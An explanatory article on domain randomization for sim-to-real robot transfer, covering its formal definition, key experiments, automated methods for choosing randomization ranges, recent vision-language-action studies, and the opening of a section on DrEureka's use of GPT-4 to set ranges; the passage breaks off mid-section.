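# From domain randomization to language-model-directed variation in robot simulation

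## What is domain randomization, and what is it for?

Domain randomization is a technique for preparing robots in simulation for work in the real world. Engineers have the computer change the simulated environment for every training attempt, varying conditions such as friction, camera angle or table colour, so that the robot's control program meets many versions of its task before it runs on hardware. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, hoped that with enough variety in the simulator, the real world would look to the trained network like one more variation. Engineers can also use the technique to test a finished program, by varying the conditions until it fails.

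### Simulators, policies and the reality gap

A robot simulator stores a scene's *state* as numbers that give the robot's joint angles and the position and speed of each object. It uses the laws of mechanics to compute, in very short steps, how those numbers change when the motors receive a command. For example, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, simulated a robot arm in steps of 0.002 seconds and gave it a new command every twenty steps. If the robot has a camera, a renderer uses the same state to draw the image that the camera would record. Before a run, the user can set many of the numbers that control the physics and rendering. These *simulation parameters* include friction, mass, light intensity and camera position.

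A *policy* is the learned program, now usually a neural network, that turns the robot's observations into actions. One run of it, from start to success, failure or timeout, is a *rollout*. In reinforcement learning, each rollout receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to increase the total, called the *return*. This takes more practice than a physical robot can easily do. Peng and colleagues used about 100 million steps per policy, which a cluster of 100 processor cores simulated in eight hours. One real arm running continuously at its normal speed would need about 46 days.

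The difficulty comes with *sim-to-real transfer*, when a policy trained in simulation is used on a real robot. Researchers call the mismatch between simulation and reality the *reality gap*, and *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) traces it to many simplifications. Most simulators treat robot links and objects as perfectly rigid, approximate contact between surfaces with a few points, and let motors deliver the commanded force at once. In reality, parts bend, friction changes with speed, and motors lag and draw on a battery whose voltage drops under load. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a simulator that underestimates friction, which can lead the policy to learn motor commands too weak to move the real robot. Training can make the problem worse because it reinforces whatever raises the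 return in the simulator, including movements that work only because of an error in the simulated physics.

Better simulators help, but Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that accuracy alone will not close the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from the *performance gap*, the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. The reality gap may not have to close, because a policy that tolerates it can have a small performance gap even if the simulator is poor. Domain randomization is an attempt to produce such policies.

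### The formal definition

Write the parameters that the engineer has decided to vary as a vector $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability distribution from which the computer draws it. In the plain version that *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) sets out, each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, its *randomization range*, and the computer draws a value uniformly between the two at the start of each rollout. For a policy with network weights $\theta$, the expected return in the one environment that $x$ describes is

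$$J(\theta, x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $T$ is the length of the rollout, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises this for one fixed $x$. With domain randomization, in the formulation of Muratore and colleagues, the algorithm maximises the average over $p(x)$:

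$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}\left[J(\theta, x)\right]$$

The outer average is the only change. The task stays the same because the reward function and discount factor do not vary with the draw.

Drawing $x$ once per rollout is a convention. Muratore and colleagues note that it has no rigorous justification, but they give a practical reason for it. If the sizes of stacked cubes changed at every time step, the cubes would overlap or lose contact, and the stack would move for no physical reason. Some quantities can safely change more often. Peng and colleagues held masses and friction fixed for a whole rollout but redrew the sensor noise and the delay between commands at each step.

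For example, a robot arm with one camera might have to pick a mug off a kitchen counter and set it on a shelf. The table gives a possible $p(x)$ for this task. Tobin et al. and Peng et al. used most of these ranges, but with objects other than a mug.

| Parameter | Range | Origin of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Texture of mug, counter and walls | a random colour, a gradient between two colours, or a checker pattern of two | Tobin and colleagues |
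| Lighting | one to four lamps, anywhere above the counter | invented for this example |
| Camera position | anywhere in a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box around the real camera's approximate place | Tobin and colleagues |
| Camera direction | up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) off target | Tobin and colleagues |
| Mass of the object | 0.1 to 0.4 kg | Peng and colleagues, for a puck |
| Friction of the object | 0.1 to 5 | Peng and colleagues, for a puck |
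| Delay between commands | 40 milliseconds plus a random extra, averaging 1 to 8 | Peng and colleagues |

The upper rows cover what the camera records, and the lower rows cover how things move. Following an earlier survey, Liu and David (2026), in *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data*, call the first kind *visual* randomization and the second *dynamics* randomization. The two work somewhat differently.

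*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a formal account of visual domain randomization. An image depends on properties that matter for the task, such as where the mug stands, and on others that do not, such as the pattern on the counter. If the right answer is the same for every pattern, a network that minimises its average error over many patterns has to produce an output that hardly changes with the pattern. This would explain why textures that exist on no real object can still be useful in training. A policy cannot do well by ignoring mass and friction, however, because the right push for a heavy object is the wrong one for a light object. It has to find actions that work tolerably across the whole range, or infer the mass and friction from the object's recent movement. Implausible values are also less appealing for dynamics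 than for textures. Muratore and colleagues know of no research suggesting that physically impossible dynamics, such as negative masses, help, and such values can make the simulation numerically unstable.

### Where the method came from

The idea is older than deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Jakobi and colleagues, who in 1995 added random noise to simulated sensors and actuators and achieved what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. Recent methods differ by changing the simulator's own parameters. Three papers from 2016 and 2017 show what this could do with neural networks, though their evidence needs careful interpretation.

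In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a small quadrotor drone to fly through indoor corridors from single camera images, using no real images in training. They modelled twelve corridors by hand, kept nine for training, and randomized the wall textures, lights and furniture. The network scored each cell of a 41 × 41 grid laid over the image, and the drone flew towards the cell with the best score. In one building in Berkeley it covered about 164 metres with six collisions, and in a second, narrower one about 55 metres with four. A simpler controller, trained only to recognise a metre of free space ahead, collided thirteen and seven times over nearly the same distances.

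Those flights are weak evidence about randomization, however, since the simpler controller had also trained in the randomized corridors. The relevant evidence comes from a separate test, in which networks had to mark the free space in 620 real images from five corridors. A network trained on the randomized renderings did better than networks trained on the same corridors with fixed textures and lighting. It also did substantially better than a network trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a corridor much like those in the test images, so variety mattered more than realism on this task.

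Tobin and colleagues tested whether the method could be precise. Their network was an object detector rather than a policy. It estimated an object's coordinates from one webcam image, and standard planning software then moved the arm. They randomized the textures and camera positions as in the table above and scattered up to ten irrelevant objects, or distractors, over the simulated tabletop. On 480 real photographs of eight geometric shapes, the network was off by about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on its simulated training data. Using two of the most accurate detectors, a real robot picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts, many in heavy clutter.

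They also retrained the network with one ingredient missing at a time:

- With fewer than 1,000 different textures, accuracy fell significantly.
- Without camera randomization, the error for an object alone on the table rose from 1.3 to 2.0 cm.
- Without distractors in training, the error for a lone object barely moved (1.5 cm), but with other objects on the table it went from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.
- Without added image noise, almost nothing changed.

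The distractor result deserves the most attention because varying the texture, lighting and camera did little to prepare the network for clutter. The network had to be trained on scenes with clutter, which a person had to think to include.

Peng and colleagues randomized physics instead of images. Their robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table, and they varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each arm link, the damping of each joint, the puck's mass and friction, the table's height, the delay and the sensor noise. They made little effort to calibrate the simulator. Their main policy was a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier observations and actions and can therefore infer the physics as it runs. On the real robot it succeeded in 89% of 28 trials, while a policy trained without randomization failed all ten of its trials.

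That contrast somewhat overstates the benefit of randomization, because the failed policy had no memory either. A fairer comparison uses a memoryless network trained with randomization, which succeeded in 67% of 12 trials. Randomization accounts for the rise from zero to about two thirds, and memory for the rest, though the samples are too small for the exact shares to mean much. Peng and colleagues then held single parameters fixed during training and tried the resulting policies on the robot.

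| Training of the recurrent policy | Success on the real robot | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters randomized | 89% | 28 |
| Link masses fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Delay between commands fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Delay and sensor noise seem to have mattered more than friction in the pushing task, although most people would probably have guessed friction first.

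The method has since spread, and Aljalbout and colleagues say it contributed to dexterous manipulation, four-legged walking and drone racing at the level of human champions. It is still used, often with other techniques. For example, in *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation*, Díez and Aznar (2026) train on 45,225 varied simulated images and then adapt the result with 4,556 real ones.

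*How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer* (Vuong, Vikram and colleagues, 2019) describes $p(x)$ as a human design choice that earlier work had tuned by hand. A wider distribution covers more of the possible mismatch, but according to *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it also makes the learning problem harder and can make the policy more cautious. Muratore and colleagues point out that the effort of estimating the average over environments grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Researchers have since automated the choice of $p(x)$ with numerical methods, and from 2024 on some systems, including DrEureka, have used a language model to make it.

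### Training a policy and testing one

The training described so far uses $p(x)$ to find a policy that performs well on average. An engineer can also hold a trained policy's weights $\theta$ fixed and search for the values of $x$ at which it fails. This is called *failure discovery*, and it produces a set of conditions instead of a policy.

A made-up example shows how much the two aims can differ. Suppose the friction between mug and gripper varies uniformly from 0.4 to 0.9. Policy A drops the mug whenever friction is below 0.45 and otherwise always succeeds. Policy B fails in one rollout out of ten, whatever the friction. Both succeed 90% of the time, so if the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, they score the same on the training objective above. To a tester they are very different, because Policy A has a region of failure that one can locate, describe and perhaps avoid by keeping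 slippery mugs away from the robot, while Policy B has no such region. Aljalbout and colleagues note that success rates do not show where or why a transfer failed, and that two policies with equal rates may differ a good deal in robustness.

Some training methods do search for hard conditions. In what Liu and David call robust reinforcement learning, the policy trains against worst cases, such as disturbances from a second network that learns to disrupt it. The purpose is to improve the policy, so nobody needs to record the conditions. Muratore and colleagues warn that an unrestricted adversary can always create situations in which the policy has no chance. Testers face the same problem. For example, no small robot arm can lift a 50 kg mug, so a failure to lift one is of no interest.

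Evidence for one use therefore does not carry over to the other. Randomization ranges that produce policies that transfer well may still be poor at revealing where a finished policy fails, and the fact that certain conditions expose failures does not show that training on them would help.

### Numerical and semantic variation

A numerical variation, such as "friction from 0.4 to 0.9", specifies a parameter and two limits, and the simulator can use it directly. People thinking about what might go wrong in a kitchen tend to describe semantic variations instead, which are defined by what they mean for the task. For example, the counter might be wet, or somebody might have left the mug with its handle turned to the wall. A simulator has no setting called "wet", so a person or a program has to translate the description into settings it does have.

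The handle is the easier of the two. It depends on the mug's angle of rotation and its distance from the wall. Ordinary ranges for both include the awkward case, but random draws seldom produce it. Suppose the computer draws the angle uniformly from the full circle and the distance uniformly over a counter 60 cm deep. The handle points to within 15 degrees of the wall in one draw out of twelve, and the mug stands within 6 cm of the wall in one out of ten. Both happen in one draw out of 120, or about eight times in a thousand rollouts.

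Simulating the wet counter takes more judgement. Water lowers the friction under the mug, makes the surface shine, and may get onto the gripper. An engineer without a fluid simulation has to choose a stand-in for each effect and decide how strong to make it. The changes also need to be made together. If only the friction were lowered, the camera would still show a dry counter, and a policy able to slow down at the sight of a puddle would get no chance to do so. Most randomization methods draw each parameter independently, so a shiny counter is no more likely to be slippery than a dull one. Muratore and colleagues consider this independence a severe limit on what the distribution can express.

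In one early experiment, ordinary randomization ranges covered a semantic change. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of chips to the underside of their puck. The bag lowered the friction and its contents altered the contact in other ways, yet the policy still succeeded in 91% of trials, about as often as without the packet. Apparently, training on a wide range of frictions had prepared the policy well enough, even though it had never trained with chips.

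Sadeghi and Levine's drone flew into a reflective glass door that mirrored the corridor. Their wall textures included glass, but a texture is an image laid on a surface and doesn't reflect anything. The training corridors contained no reflective doors, so drawing more samples from the same ranges would not have helped, and someone would have had to think of adding such a door to the simulator.

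## How are randomization ranges chosen without a language model?

An engineer who varies a mug's friction in simulation must choose the limits of the range. A range that is too narrow may exclude the real mug's friction, and one that is too wide may produce an overcautious policy or no working policy. According to *Active Domain Randomization*, engineers adjust the limits by trial and error after a failed transfer, with little insight into how each setting affects what the policy learns. Researchers have developed several numerical methods to replace this trial and error.

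### Why a wide range can be costly

The control theory paper *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) studies systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and the motor command. The controller multiplies the state by a fixed gain. The paper takes the randomization distribution as given, and its proofs assume that a single controller can stabilise every system in that distribution.

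A made-up case shows how a wide range can break that assumption. Let $x_t$ be a robot's distance from where it should be, $u_t$ the motor command, $b$ the strength of the motor and $k$ the gain:

$$x_{t+1} = 1.5\,x_t + b\,u_t, \qquad u_t = -k\,x_t$$

Without a controller, the error grows by half at every step. With a controller, each step multiplies the error by $1.5 - bk$, so the error shrinks only if $bk$ lies between 0.5 and 2.5.

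- If the engineer knows that $b = 1$, a gain of 1.5 removes the error in one step.
- If $b$ may lie anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the gain has to be between 1 and 1.25. With a gain of 1.1 and a real motor of strength 1, 40% of the error remains after each step. The controller works, but sluggishly.
- If $b$ may lie anywhere from 0.3 to 2, no gain works for the whole range. A weak motor needs a gain above 1.67 and a strong one needs a gain below 1.25.

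A policy with memory, like the recurrent network of Peng and colleagues, can avoid this problem by estimating $b$ as it runs, which a memoryless policy can't do. Nguyen-Le and Matni note that classical robust control, which designs for the worst case in the range, often gives controllers that are too conservative. Domain randomization is less pessimistic because it optimises an average, but averaging doesn't help in the third case, where any single gain leaves some of the systems unstable.

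### The choice of ranges as an optimisation problem

Vuong and colleagues wrote down what a good choice of ranges would mean. Let $\phi$ stand for the numbers that define the distribution, such as the limits of every range, and write $p_\phi(x)$ for the distribution itself. The best $\phi$ is the one whose trained policy earns the highest return on the real robot:

$$\phi^* = \arg\max_\phi \; J_{\text{real}}\big(\theta^*(\phi)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\phi}\left[J(\theta, x)\right]$$

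The right-hand part is ordinary domain randomization. The left-hand part adds a second search around it, which is slow because testing each $\phi$ requires training a whole policy and then running it on the robot.

They trained policies in one simulator, Dart, and tested them in another, MuJoCo, which stood in for the real robot. They used two standard simulated walking machines, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker. They varied the masses and damping of the links and the strength of gravity, a total of 9 parameters for Hopper and 15 for Walker. Each parameter was drawn from its own bell curve, initially centred on Dart's value with a variance of 1. They then improved the centres and variances with the cross-entropy method, which tries a batch of candidates, keeps the best ones and draws the next batch near them.

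Over five repetitions, the optimised distribution raised the return in MuJoCo by an average of 102% for Hopper and 80% for Walker, with smallest gains of 28% and 19%. The choice of distribution mattered a great deal in these tests. Vuong and colleagues also conclude that optimisation can improve on distributions chosen by hand, but that doesn't quite follow, because their starting point was a default that used no knowledge of the task and gave gravity the same variance as the damping of a joint. An experienced engineer might have achieved part of the gain without any search.

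### Adjusting the ranges in simulation

The cheapest methods leave the real robot out of the search. OpenAI developed one of them, automatic domain randomization, for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube, and described it in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Every range starts with zero width, so the policy first trains in a single environment, with the engineers' best estimate for each parameter.
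2. In some rollouts, the algorithm picks one parameter, fixes it at the upper or lower limit of its current range, and draws the other parameters as usual. It records how well the policy does.
3. When it has enough results for that limit, it compares their average with two thresholds. If the average is above the higher threshold, the limit moves outward by a fixed step. If the average is below the lower threshold, the limit moves inward. Otherwise it stays put.
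4. The remaining rollouts draw every parameter from the current ranges and supply the training data.

Suppose the mug's friction range currently runs from 0.6 to 0.9, the step is 0.05, and the thresholds are 80% and 40% success. If the policy succeeds in 85% of the rollouts with friction at exactly 0.6, the lower limit drops to 0.55. If it then succeeds in only 30% at 0.55, the limit goes back to 0.6 until more training improves the policy. The task therefore gets harder roughly as fast as the policy improves, and nobody has to guess the final limits.

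The resulting limits describe what the policy can handle in the simulator. The procedure uses no data from the real robot, so a friction range may grow far beyond what a real mug could have, or stop short of the real value. The procedure also tests one limit at a time, so it can miss failures that depend on several parameters at once. If a policy fails only when friction, motor strength and delay are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, testing the friction limit triggers that failure in one rollout out of a hundred, which hardly changes the average performance.

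*Active Domain Randomization*, which shares the abbreviation ADR with OpenAI's method, keeps the outer limits fixed and changes how often the computer draws each value between them. The researchers first checked whether this could matter by varying only the strength of the main engine in a simple lunar landing simulation, from 8 to 20, with 13 as the default. Weaker engines make landing harder, and below 7.5 it becomes impossible. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than one trained uniformly across it.

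That experiment relied on knowing which values were hard. Usually nobody does, so the method trains a *sampler* to find them. The sampler is a group of small policies of its own, and its actions are changes to the simulation parameters. It proposes a set of values, and the robot's policy runs once in the resulting environment and once in a fixed reference environment. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to tell from a rollout $\tau$ which of the two environments it came from. The sampler then receives the reward

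$$r_D = \log D_\psi(y \mid \tau)$$

where $D_\psi$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the label $y$, that the environment was a randomized one. The reward is high where the policy behaves recognisably differently from how it behaves in the reference environment. A further term in the update pushes the members of the group apart, so that they do not all propose the same values. The robot's policy trains only on the proposed environments. As it learns to handle them, its behaviour there becomes harder to tell from its reference behaviour, the reward falls, and the sampler moves on.

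In the landing task, the sampler drew values almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps. It then concentrated on strong engines until the policy had mastered them at about 800,000 steps, and then shifted to weak ones. The final policy came close to the one trained on the hand-picked range. In a second simulation, an arm had to push a puck, which kept sliding after a push in only a quarter of the training environments. The sampler favoured the most slippery pucks. The policy beat uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions, even though some of the test pucks were more slippery than any in training. The researchers also report more consistent results on real robot arms and with an arm whose joints had eight varied settings, too many for a person to see which combinations are hard.

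However, the reward measures how much the policy's behaviour changes, which is only a proxy for difficulty. A good policy should push a heavy puck harder than a light one, and the discriminator could detect that difference even if both pushes succeed. Somebody also had to set the lower limit of the engine range at 8 to exclude impossible environments. If the range had extended down to 5, no policy could have landed at the lowest values as it does in the reference environment, and the sampler would presumably have kept returning to them.

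### Tuning on real rollouts

Two other methods use trials on the real robot to find out which simulated conditions are relevant. SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues introduced in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), trains a policy on an initial distribution of simulator parameters, then runs it on the robot and records the trajectory. It runs the same policy in simulation with many parameter settings sampled from the distribution and measures how far each simulated trajectory departs from the real one. SimOpt then shifts the distribution a limited amount towards the settings that match best, trains the policy further and repeats the process.

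BayRn, from *Data-Efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2021) by Muratore and three co-authors, chooses $\phi$ using the policy's return on the real robot. It trains a policy for one choice of $\phi$ and measures its return in a few real rollouts. After several such trials, it fits a statistical model that predicts the real return for untried choices of $\phi$ and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a $\phi$ whose predicted return is high or very uncertain. This is Bayesian optimisation, which suits problems where only a few trials are practical. Here, each trial needs a full training run and time on the robot.

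BayRn comes closer than SimOpt to the objective that Vuong and colleagues wrote down. They object that SimOpt matches trajectories, which is only a proxy for how well the policy performs on the robot. A simulator could match a gripper's real motion in every respect except the moment of contact with the mug, and that moment might decide the task. But SimOpt can learn more from one rollout, because a recorded trajectory contains many measurements and a return is a single number. Both methods need a real robot, and both have to run policies on it that were trained on poor early distributions.

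### Structured domain randomization

The methods so far adjust numbers without regard to what the numbers mean. *Structured Domain Randomization* (2018), by Prakash and colleagues, used knowledge of how street scenes are arranged to generate synthetic images for training a network to detect cars in street photographs. Ordinary domain randomization would scatter cars and other objects over an image at random. Prakash and colleagues' program instead chose a type of scene, laid out a road with lanes and pavements, and then placed objects where they belong, such as cars in lanes. Colours, lighting, positions and numbers of objects still varied at random within this structure. Detectors trained on these images did better on real street photographs than detectors trained with ordinary domain randomization.

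One likely reason is that an object's surroundings help identify it. A small grey patch in a lane is probably a distant car, but a network can learn this only from images where cars tend to be in lanes. The experiment tested an image detector, so it is weaker evidence about robot control policies.

Structured randomization also deals with the independence problem from the wet-counter example. An engineer could write a rule that puts water on the counter in a tenth of the rollouts and, whenever it does, lowers the friction and raises the shine. The variation is meaningful because a person has worked out beforehand which conditions occur together. But people had to write the rules for streets, and a kitchen needs different ones.

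### What a person still has to supply

All of these methods start from decisions that someone has already made.

| Method | What a person supplies | What then changes the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy search of Vuong and colleagues | list of parameters, type of distribution, starting centres and variances | return in the target environment |
| Automatic domain randomization | list of parameters, starting values, thresholds, step size | success at the limits, in simulation |
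| *Active Domain Randomization* | list of parameters, outer limits, reference environment | change in the policy's behaviour, in simulation |
| SimOpt | list of parameters, starting distribution, measure of mismatch | match with real trajectories |
| BayRn | list of parameters, limits for the search over $\phi$ | return on the real robot |
| Structured domain randomization | scene types, placement rules, probabilities | nothing during training |

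The list of parameters matters most, because a search can only vary the parameters on it. Sadeghi and Levine's list, for example, had no reflective doors. The list also depends on the simulator, which may have no parameter for a bent gripper finger or a sticky handle.

The lists of randomized parameters change slowly. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot to copy human movements, varies friction, mass, controller gains, motor strength and control delay, and gives the robot random pushes. Peng and colleagues had already varied friction, mass and delay in 2017.

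The starting point also matters, mainly because it affects how much computation the search needs. Vuong and colleagues hoped that researchers would find general principles for choosing $\phi$, or starting values that carry over between robots and tasks, so that the search would not have to begin from scratch every time.

### Which factors help current robot policies

*Vision-language-action models* (VLAs) are robot policies built on a model pretrained on images and text. A VLA takes camera images and an instruction such as "stack the bowls" and outputs motor commands. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied which kinds of randomization help such a policy most. They trained an existing VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations per task, using no real training data and randomizing one factor at a time. They then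 tested the resulting policies on a real two-armed robot, and the study as a whole included more than 10,000 real trials. The tasks were pressing a bell, placing a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles.

The table shows the mean of the five real success rates that they report for each kind of training.

| Randomized in training | Extent | Mean real success |
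|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 7% |
| Distractors | drawn from 731 objects | 8% |
| Lighting | colour, type, intensity and position | 13% |
| Background | 11,000 textures | 15% |
| Camera position | up to 1 cm | 21% |
| Table height | up to 3 cm either way | 27% |
| All five | | 38% |

Varying the table height by a few centimetres helped more than varying the scene with 11,000 textures. This is striking because the real trials varied the tablecloth, lighting, objects, clutter and object positions, but table height was not among the listed variations. Jin and colleagues think that spatial variation strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. A policy trained with one exact geometry may learn to reach a fixed distance for an object at a given place in the image, so a small error in the simulated table height could make it miss.

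Their results for clutter seem to conflict with those of Tobin and colleagues, whose detector needed distractors in training. In the real trials with distractors on the table, policies trained with distractors succeeded about 9% of the time over the five tasks, and policies trained with varied table heights about 15%. The results probably differ because the two systems had different weaknesses. Tobin and colleagues' detector already worked well on a clear table, so clutter was its main remaining difficulty. Without randomization, the VLA failed at most tasks even on a clear table, and clutter was one difficulty among several. The value of randomizing a factor apparently depends on what else causes the robot to fail, so a ranking from one robot may not hold for another.

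Jin and colleagues also compared the usual single draw of parameters per rollout with a new draw at every simulation step, for the background, the lighting and the camera position. Redrawing at every step raised mean real-world success by about 6 percentage points for the camera and for the background, but by less than 1 for the lighting. They attribute the gain to the policy attending more to the objects and less to the background. They kept table height and distractors fixed within each rollout to keep the task stable.

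The ranking covers only appearance and geometry. Jin and colleagues did not train on ranges of friction or mass, so their study cannot show how those compare with table height. In a variant of the same model, further training by reinforcement learning also raised mean real-world success from 5.6% to 33.4% without randomization, and to 42.8% with it.

A smaller experiment also suggests that varied appearance is not enough. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a VLA called $\pi_{0.5}$ on a pick-and-place task in a simulator with 441 combinations of 21 table textures and 21 backgrounds. It succeeded in 10.9% of trials on the real robot. Their method, which mixes reinforcement learning in simulation with a few dozen real demonstrations, reached 81.3%. This comparison does not isolate the effect of randomization, because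 the first policy had no real demonstrations. Training on the real demonstrations alone gave 71.9%, so most of the difference may come from the demonstrations.

### Measuring the robot first

A wide range compensates for uncertainty about the robot's physical properties. An engineer can also reduce that uncertainty by measuring the robot and setting the simulator to match, which is called *system identification*. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared the two approaches on a simulated pendulum. One simulator stood in for the real pendulum, with a mass of 2.0 and a rod length of 1.5, both hidden from the learner. The engineer's initial guess was 1.0 for each. The learner could run up to 50 rollouts on the "real" pendulum, applying random torques and estimating the two values from noisy measurements. It then trained a policy either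 at the estimated values or over a range extending up to 50% above and below them.

Returns in this task are negative, and values closer to zero are better. Without measurement, the policy scored −771. Five measurement rollouts brought this to about −420 and ten to −344, after which further measurement changed little. Once any measurements were available, widening the range did not help, and the widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198 points, depending on the number of rollouts. The estimates were still quite inaccurate after 50 rollouts, with a mean error of 0.64 compared with 1.12 for the first guess. Even so, training at an inaccurate estimate worked better than training on a range around it.

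Rizvi and Tomar then tried a range from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters, with no measurements. The range contained the true values, but the policy scored −749, hardly better than with the wrong first guess. They attribute this to training one policy to handle every pendulum in the range, which leaves it mediocre on any particular one. They also concede that the wide range may have needed more training. When they moved the true values further from the guess, a wide range did help an engineer who had taken no measurements.

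The experiment favours measurement because both simulators used the same equations, so some choice of two numbers would have reproduced "reality" exactly. Real robots also differ from a simulator in ways that no choice of parameters can correct, and Rizvi and Tomar expect randomization to be more useful there. They advise measuring what one can and randomizing the remaining uncertainty. In Jin and colleagues' study, measuring the table height and correcting the simulator might have achieved part of what the 3 cm range did, though they did not test this.

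### Variation on a very large scale

*MolmoB0T* (2026) makes the strongest case that broad variation can be enough if there is a lot of it. Its developers generated 1.7 million simulated demonstrations in about 94,000 indoor environments, with more than 11,000 different objects to pick up or open. Scripted planning software carried out the tasks, and a VLA learned to imitate it. The developers randomized lights, textures, friction, inertia and joint damping. They placed the external camera at any angle around the workspace, 20 to 80 cm from its centre and 5 to 60 cm above it, and chose a new position if the gripper and the relevant objects were not all visible. Jin and colleagues, by comparison, moved their camera by up to 1 cm.

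The developers trained the policy without real robot data. In 120 real pick-and-place trials across a kitchen, a workroom, a bedroom and an office, it succeeded 79.2% of the time. The version of $\pi_{0.5}$ they used for comparison, which was trained on more than 10,000 hours of real robot data, succeeded 39.2% of the time.

The two policies differ in design as well as data, so to compare the data more directly, the developers trained the architecture of an older VLA, $\pi_0$, on their simulated data alone. It succeeded in about 47% of the trials, compared with 9% for $\pi_0$ trained on real data. Camera position accounts for some of the gap with $\pi_{0.5}$. In the kitchen, where the camera was in the over-the-shoulder position common in $\pi_{0.5}$'s training data, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 63% and the simulation-trained policy 70%. Varying the camera position widely was therefore probably one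 of the more valuable parts of the variation, which is consistent with the results of Jin and colleagues.

A language model had almost no part in directing this variation. *MolmoB0T* reports using one in data generation only to write object descriptions of one to five words for the instructions. Another model checked that each description fitted the intended object better than its neighbours. The physical, visual and camera parameters came from fixed distributions. The rooms came from MolmoSpaces, an existing collection that the paper describes as procedurally generated, meaning that a program assembled them according to rules. The policy contains a pretrained vision-language model, but that model learns from the variation and does not choose it. Excellent transfer is thus possible without a language model directing the physics or the scenes. The developers did not compare their data with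 data generated under a language model's direction, so it is unknown whether such direction would have achieved the same transfer with fewer demonstrations.

More variety did not always help. In separate experiments on picking up objects, the developers changed one property of the training data at a time. Success rose with the number of demonstrations. Adding classes of object helped in simulation, but on the real robot the benefit soon levelled off. Adding environments while keeping the number of demonstrations at 50,000 had little effect. The developers suggest that the pretrained vision model may already cope with unfamiliar rooms, and they caution that even their smallest set of environments was fairly varied, because each environment contains several rooms.

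The planner also skewed the training data, because the developers discarded its failed attempts. It succeeded in about 80% of attempts at the easiest task and 25% at the hardest. Settings that were difficult for the planner are therefore rarer in the training data than in the distributions they were drawn from. *Active Domain Randomization* instead favours settings that are difficult for the policy.

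Opening doors was much less successful than picking up objects. The developers trained a separate policy for this task and tried it three times on each of three real doors. It grasped the handle in four of the nine trials and opened the door in two. Hardware faults spoiled several attempts, so these results are weak evidence of the policy's general ability. However, it grasped the handle in all three trials on the door with a common handle arrangement, but only once in six trials on the other two doors, which both had the handle on the right. The developers note that such doors were underrepresented in the training data of 79,000 simulated door openings.

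## How does DrEureka let a language model set the ranges?

Every method in the previous section starts from limits or starting values that a person has picked. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, gave part of that work to GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023 and has since replaced with much stronger ones. They reasoned that choosing ranges takes common-sense knowledge of physics, such as knowing that friction matters to a robot that walks on different floors, and that a language model has picked up much of this knowledge from text. Their method, DrEureka, has three stages:

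1. GPT-4 writes a reward function, and reinforcement learning uses it to train an initial policy without any randomization.
2. A program tests this policy in altered simulations and records, for each simulation parameter, the range of values at which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 reads these ranges and writes 16 sets of randomization ranges. Each set is then the basis for training a new policy with the same reward function.

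Ma and colleagues applied the method to three tasks. A Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, had to run forward at 2 metres per second. A robot hand with three fingers and a thumb had to turn a cube in its palm. In the third task, the Go1 had to balance on a yoga ball.

### Writing the reward function

The first stage reuses the search from *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which was designed for tasks that stay in simulation. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. It then writes 16 candidate reward functions as Python programs. Some do not run, but in every environment the *Eureka* team tried, the first batch contained at least one that did. Eureka trains a policy with each working candidate and scores the policy with a fixed measure of success at the task. GPT-4 then receives the best candidate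 and a summary of its training, and writes 16 new versions. Each search lasts five rounds, and Eureka runs five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidates. DrEureka keeps these settings.

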